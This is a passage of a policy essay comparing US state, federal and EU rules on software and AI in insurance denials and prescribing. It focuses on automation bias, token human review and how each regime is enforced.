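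The duty is also hard to enforce, because neither a signature nor a high rate of agreement with the software shows whether the director thought about the case. A regulator would need the insurer's logs to find out. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, Arizona no longer requires the medical director to sign the written denial, although insurers must keep an internal record of who was responsible.

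Nebraska's law also protects the reviewer's freedom to disagree by barring companies that review requests from being paid according to how many they deny, and from rewarding or penalising reviewers on that basis. The companies could still set a daily target for closed cases, which would favour denial if approving a request against the software's advice took longer.

### Keeping the software out of the denial

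Texas appears to have the strictest rule. The Texas Legislature prohibited automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", which on a broad reading could cover a recommendation that sways a physician. An earlier draft of *S.B. No. 815* would also have barred a system from suggesting, recommending or assisting in a denial. Because the final ban omits those words, an insurer could argue that software may still recommend refusing the man's scan as long as a physician makes the decision. But the law's definition of an automated decision system includes systems that only "suggest, or recommend", which supports the broader reading, so a court could plausibly go either way.

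The Texas law bans automated denials but not automated approvals, and it states that the ban doesn't affect the use of AI for administrative support or fraud detection. The Kansas researchers' summary overstates the restriction by saying that insurers may use AI only for those two purposes.

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), in the version that went to its final House vote, also barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care, and from replacing the provider's role in the decision. The law took effect in October 2025. Alston & Bird's *New Maryland Law Regulates Use of AI in Health Care Utilization Management* (2025) interprets it as reserving decisions on medical necessity for human clinicians. As in Texas, it is less clear how much the software is allowed to influence the clinician.

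### What counts as AI, and who checks

An insurer can sometimes avoid a rule about AI by using a simpler program. Alabama defines AI as a system that can improve its performance through learned experience. A fixed list like Cigna's PxDx, or the logic trees Michigan used to find fraud, would probably fall outside that definition, although both produced large numbers of decisions that no one had examined. In that case, Alabama's duties concerning the AI itself would not apply, but its separate requirement that a clinician make the denial may apply whatever software the insurer uses. California and Maryland cover simpler programs too, because their rules apply to any "algorithm, or other software tool".

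Alabama's enforcement is weaker still. An insurer can satisfy the law's main duties, including the clinician's role in denials, through an attestation by its own representative. The representative is allowed to rely reasonably on internal policies and outside vendors, and so may never have looked at how reviewers work. The state can investigate and order corrections, but it can fine insurers only for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, and each fine is capped at $5,000. It can also suspend or revoke an insurer's licence, which is a much more serious threat if regulators are willing to use it.

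### Federal rules and the people state laws don't reach

Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. KFF explains that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these plans from state insurance laws and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review. So the same insurer could handle requests from two colleagues in California when only one of them is entitled to the review that SB 1120 describes.

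ERISA also requires "full and fair" review, but the federal government hasn't explained what that means when software is involved. The US Department of Labor brought a case against a large claims administrator that it accused of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each one. The company agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients. The case may not have involved AI, which suggests that older legal duties can apply to automated denials if someone enforces them.

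Medicare Advantage plans have clearer instructions. Under a rule in effect since January 2024, they must base medical necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual", and a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review denials. The federal Medicare agency has also indicated that the plans' software must take account of the treating doctor's recommendations, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. The 2024 rule requires the professional to review the denial but not to reach an independent decision. The government proposed further safeguards against bias in AI in 2024 but didn't adopt them. In traditional Medicare, the WISeR pilot separately requires clinicians to decide on denials.

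The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a national standard. According to KFF, the proposal would override "cumbersome" state laws but preserve general protections against fraud and consumer harm. It is unclear whether the framework would override rules about insurance denials. An earlier attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years failed, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. As of May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care, so the state rules stood. A federal lawsuit has delayed enforcement of Colorado's general AI law but doesn't affect its law on insurance reviews, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted*.

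### Clinical software and the FDA

The FDA's exemption for decision-support software sets conditions for the software rather than the reviewer. One condition is that the software must let a clinician review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption covers only recommendations to a health professional, so software that renews a prescription by itself doesn't qualify.

The FDA's 2022 guidance discussed automation bias, including errors of commission and omission. The agency considered the bias more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options, and when a doctor has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treated software as a medical device if it gave a single answer or supported urgent decisions.

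In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that recommends a single option. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for the exemption. Because this is a choice not to enforce the law, the FDA could reverse it more easily than Congress could change the exemption.

The FDA's original distinction was reasonable, but in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it came in a list. Although the comparison was loose, it casts doubt on whether listing alternatives is enough to protect a doctor.

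The 2022 guidance also recommended that software alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data. This would have helped the woman on lisinopril more, because a message that no potassium result was available would have given her doctor a specific reason to open the laboratory page, however many options the software suggested.

The FDA doesn't do this kind of review for the software insurers use to decide coverage. KFF notes that some people have suggested it should. Testing before sale could show whether a program misses information such as leg weakness, but not whether the physician who receives its rating has time to read the file.

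### Europe's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any given case. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

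These articles are better than the American insurance laws at covering the reviewer's power to disagree, but they are less specific about the individual case. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read each patient's file, and oversight may be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. An organisation may therefore be able to comply by having someone monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

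The duty concerning automation bias is also fairly modest. In the Pakistani trial, physicians trained to judge AI output critically still missed planted errors. A hospital could train its doctors about automation bias but give them only 15 seconds per case. The requirement to provide support might be used against such a hospital, but the Act doesn't specify how much time is enough.

Few patients can rely on these duties yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which under the original Act include many medical devices. The list covers software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for health services, and software that sets prices or assesses risk in health insurance. It doesn't explicitly include private insurers'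 decisions on individual claims, so the insurer in the man's case might not have to meet Article 14 even after 2027.

### The GDPR and scores that decide

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

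The word "solely" in Article 22 raises the same problem as "sole basis" in Nebraska. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On that interpretation, a decision that gets only a nominal review is still solely automated.

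The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score, and it wouldn't reveal how it weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that applicants otherwise couldn't get an explanation, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was made and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

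A similar argument might apply to a contractor that scores requests for a European health insurer. If the insurer's physicians refused nearly every request with a poor score, a court could treat the score as the decision even though a physician signed each refusal. This test depends on how closely outcomes follow the score, while an American "sole basis" clause depends on whether anything besides the software contributed. One weakness of the test is that careful physicians would also follow a very accurate score most of the time. The judgment also concerned a score passed between two companies, so its effect on a score that an insurer produces and uses itself is less certain.

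Even when Article 22 applies, it doesn't always require a person to examine the case before the decision is made. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person might not review the case until the patient asks. The man could insist that someone read his doctor's note, but by then the refusal would have delayed his scan.

### Why machines may approve but not deny

Many American laws let software approve a request alone but allow only a person to deny one. Colorado expressly permits AI for "expedited approvals", and a Georgia law that takes effect in 2027 lets AI participate in decisions but requires a licensed provider to approve any denial. Tina Orwall, the senator who sponsored Washington's law, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm.

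A more practical argument is that an insurer's approval rarely decides treatment by itself. The man's doctor examined him and asked for the scan, so at least one clinician has judged it appropriate when software approves it. A refusal by software in effect overrules the only clinician who saw him.

Approvals can hurt people too, for example by leading to needless operations. An earlier draft of California's law (LegiScan, *CA SB1120*) would have required a licensed physician to supervise AI tools that informed approvals as well as denials. The final law dropped that requirement. Fully supervising approvals would have used up much of the time the software saves, but the state could have required insurers to have physicians check a random sample of them.

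The objection is much stronger for prescriptions. When software renews the woman's lisinopril, the approval is the medical decision, and no other clinician has recently concluded that she should keep taking it. A rule that protected her would require a person to review renewals that might be unsafe, while software could safely refuse to renew and send her to a doctor. Utah's waivers let companies test software on approvals, which insurance laws treat as harmless. Copying the insurance rule into prescribing would wrongly put the human check on refusals instead of renewals.

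Better questions are which error would do more harm and whether another clinician checks the software's output before it affects the patient. Indiana's 2026 law takes a similar approach to billing by requiring insurers and providers each to check the decisions they stand to gain from. According to Silverboard and colleagues, insurers may not use AI as the sole basis for reducing a claim without a professional's review of the medical record, and providers may not submit AI-prepared claims unless a person has checked them.

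### Have these laws changed outcomes?

There is little evidence yet on whether these laws have reduced wrongful denials. Several took effect in 2026, and Colorado's and Utah's are not yet in force. They may also change less than their supporters hope, because insurers already used AI mostly for approvals. In the insurance commissioners' survey, as summarised by the Kansas researchers, 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12% to deny them. Those figures exclude software that only sends requests to reviewers, who then deny them.

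The laws could still reduce denials by making them more expensive. A proper review of each nerve-test denial would have cost Cigna more than the denial saved, so a law requiring such reviews would probably have led it to pay for the test. If a doctor could comply by clicking a button, the insurer would keep nearly all the saving. Requiring real review would protect patients who needed the test, but insurers would also pay for some tests that nobody needed.

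New reporting rules may eventually show whether anything like this happens. Maryland insurers must report each quarter how many denials they issue and whether they used AI or other software to make them, and Washington insurers must report how many prior authorization requests they denied with AI's help. The counts won't show how many denials were wrong. They also depend on what each insurer considers using software in a denial. An insurer that uses a score only to choose which requests reach a physician might report that it didn't use software to make the denial.

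The ERISA exemption would let researchers measure the law's effect by comparing how an insurer's denial rates changed after June 2026 in its state-regulated and self-funded plans in Washington. A fall only in the state-regulated plans would suggest that the law made a difference. If denials fell in both, the insurer might have changed its procedures for everyone, or something unrelated might have caused the fall, so researchers would also need data from a state without such a law. Independent physicians would then have to review a sample of denials from before and after, because a lower denial rate could mean that the insurer made fewer mistakes or that it paid for more unnecessary care.
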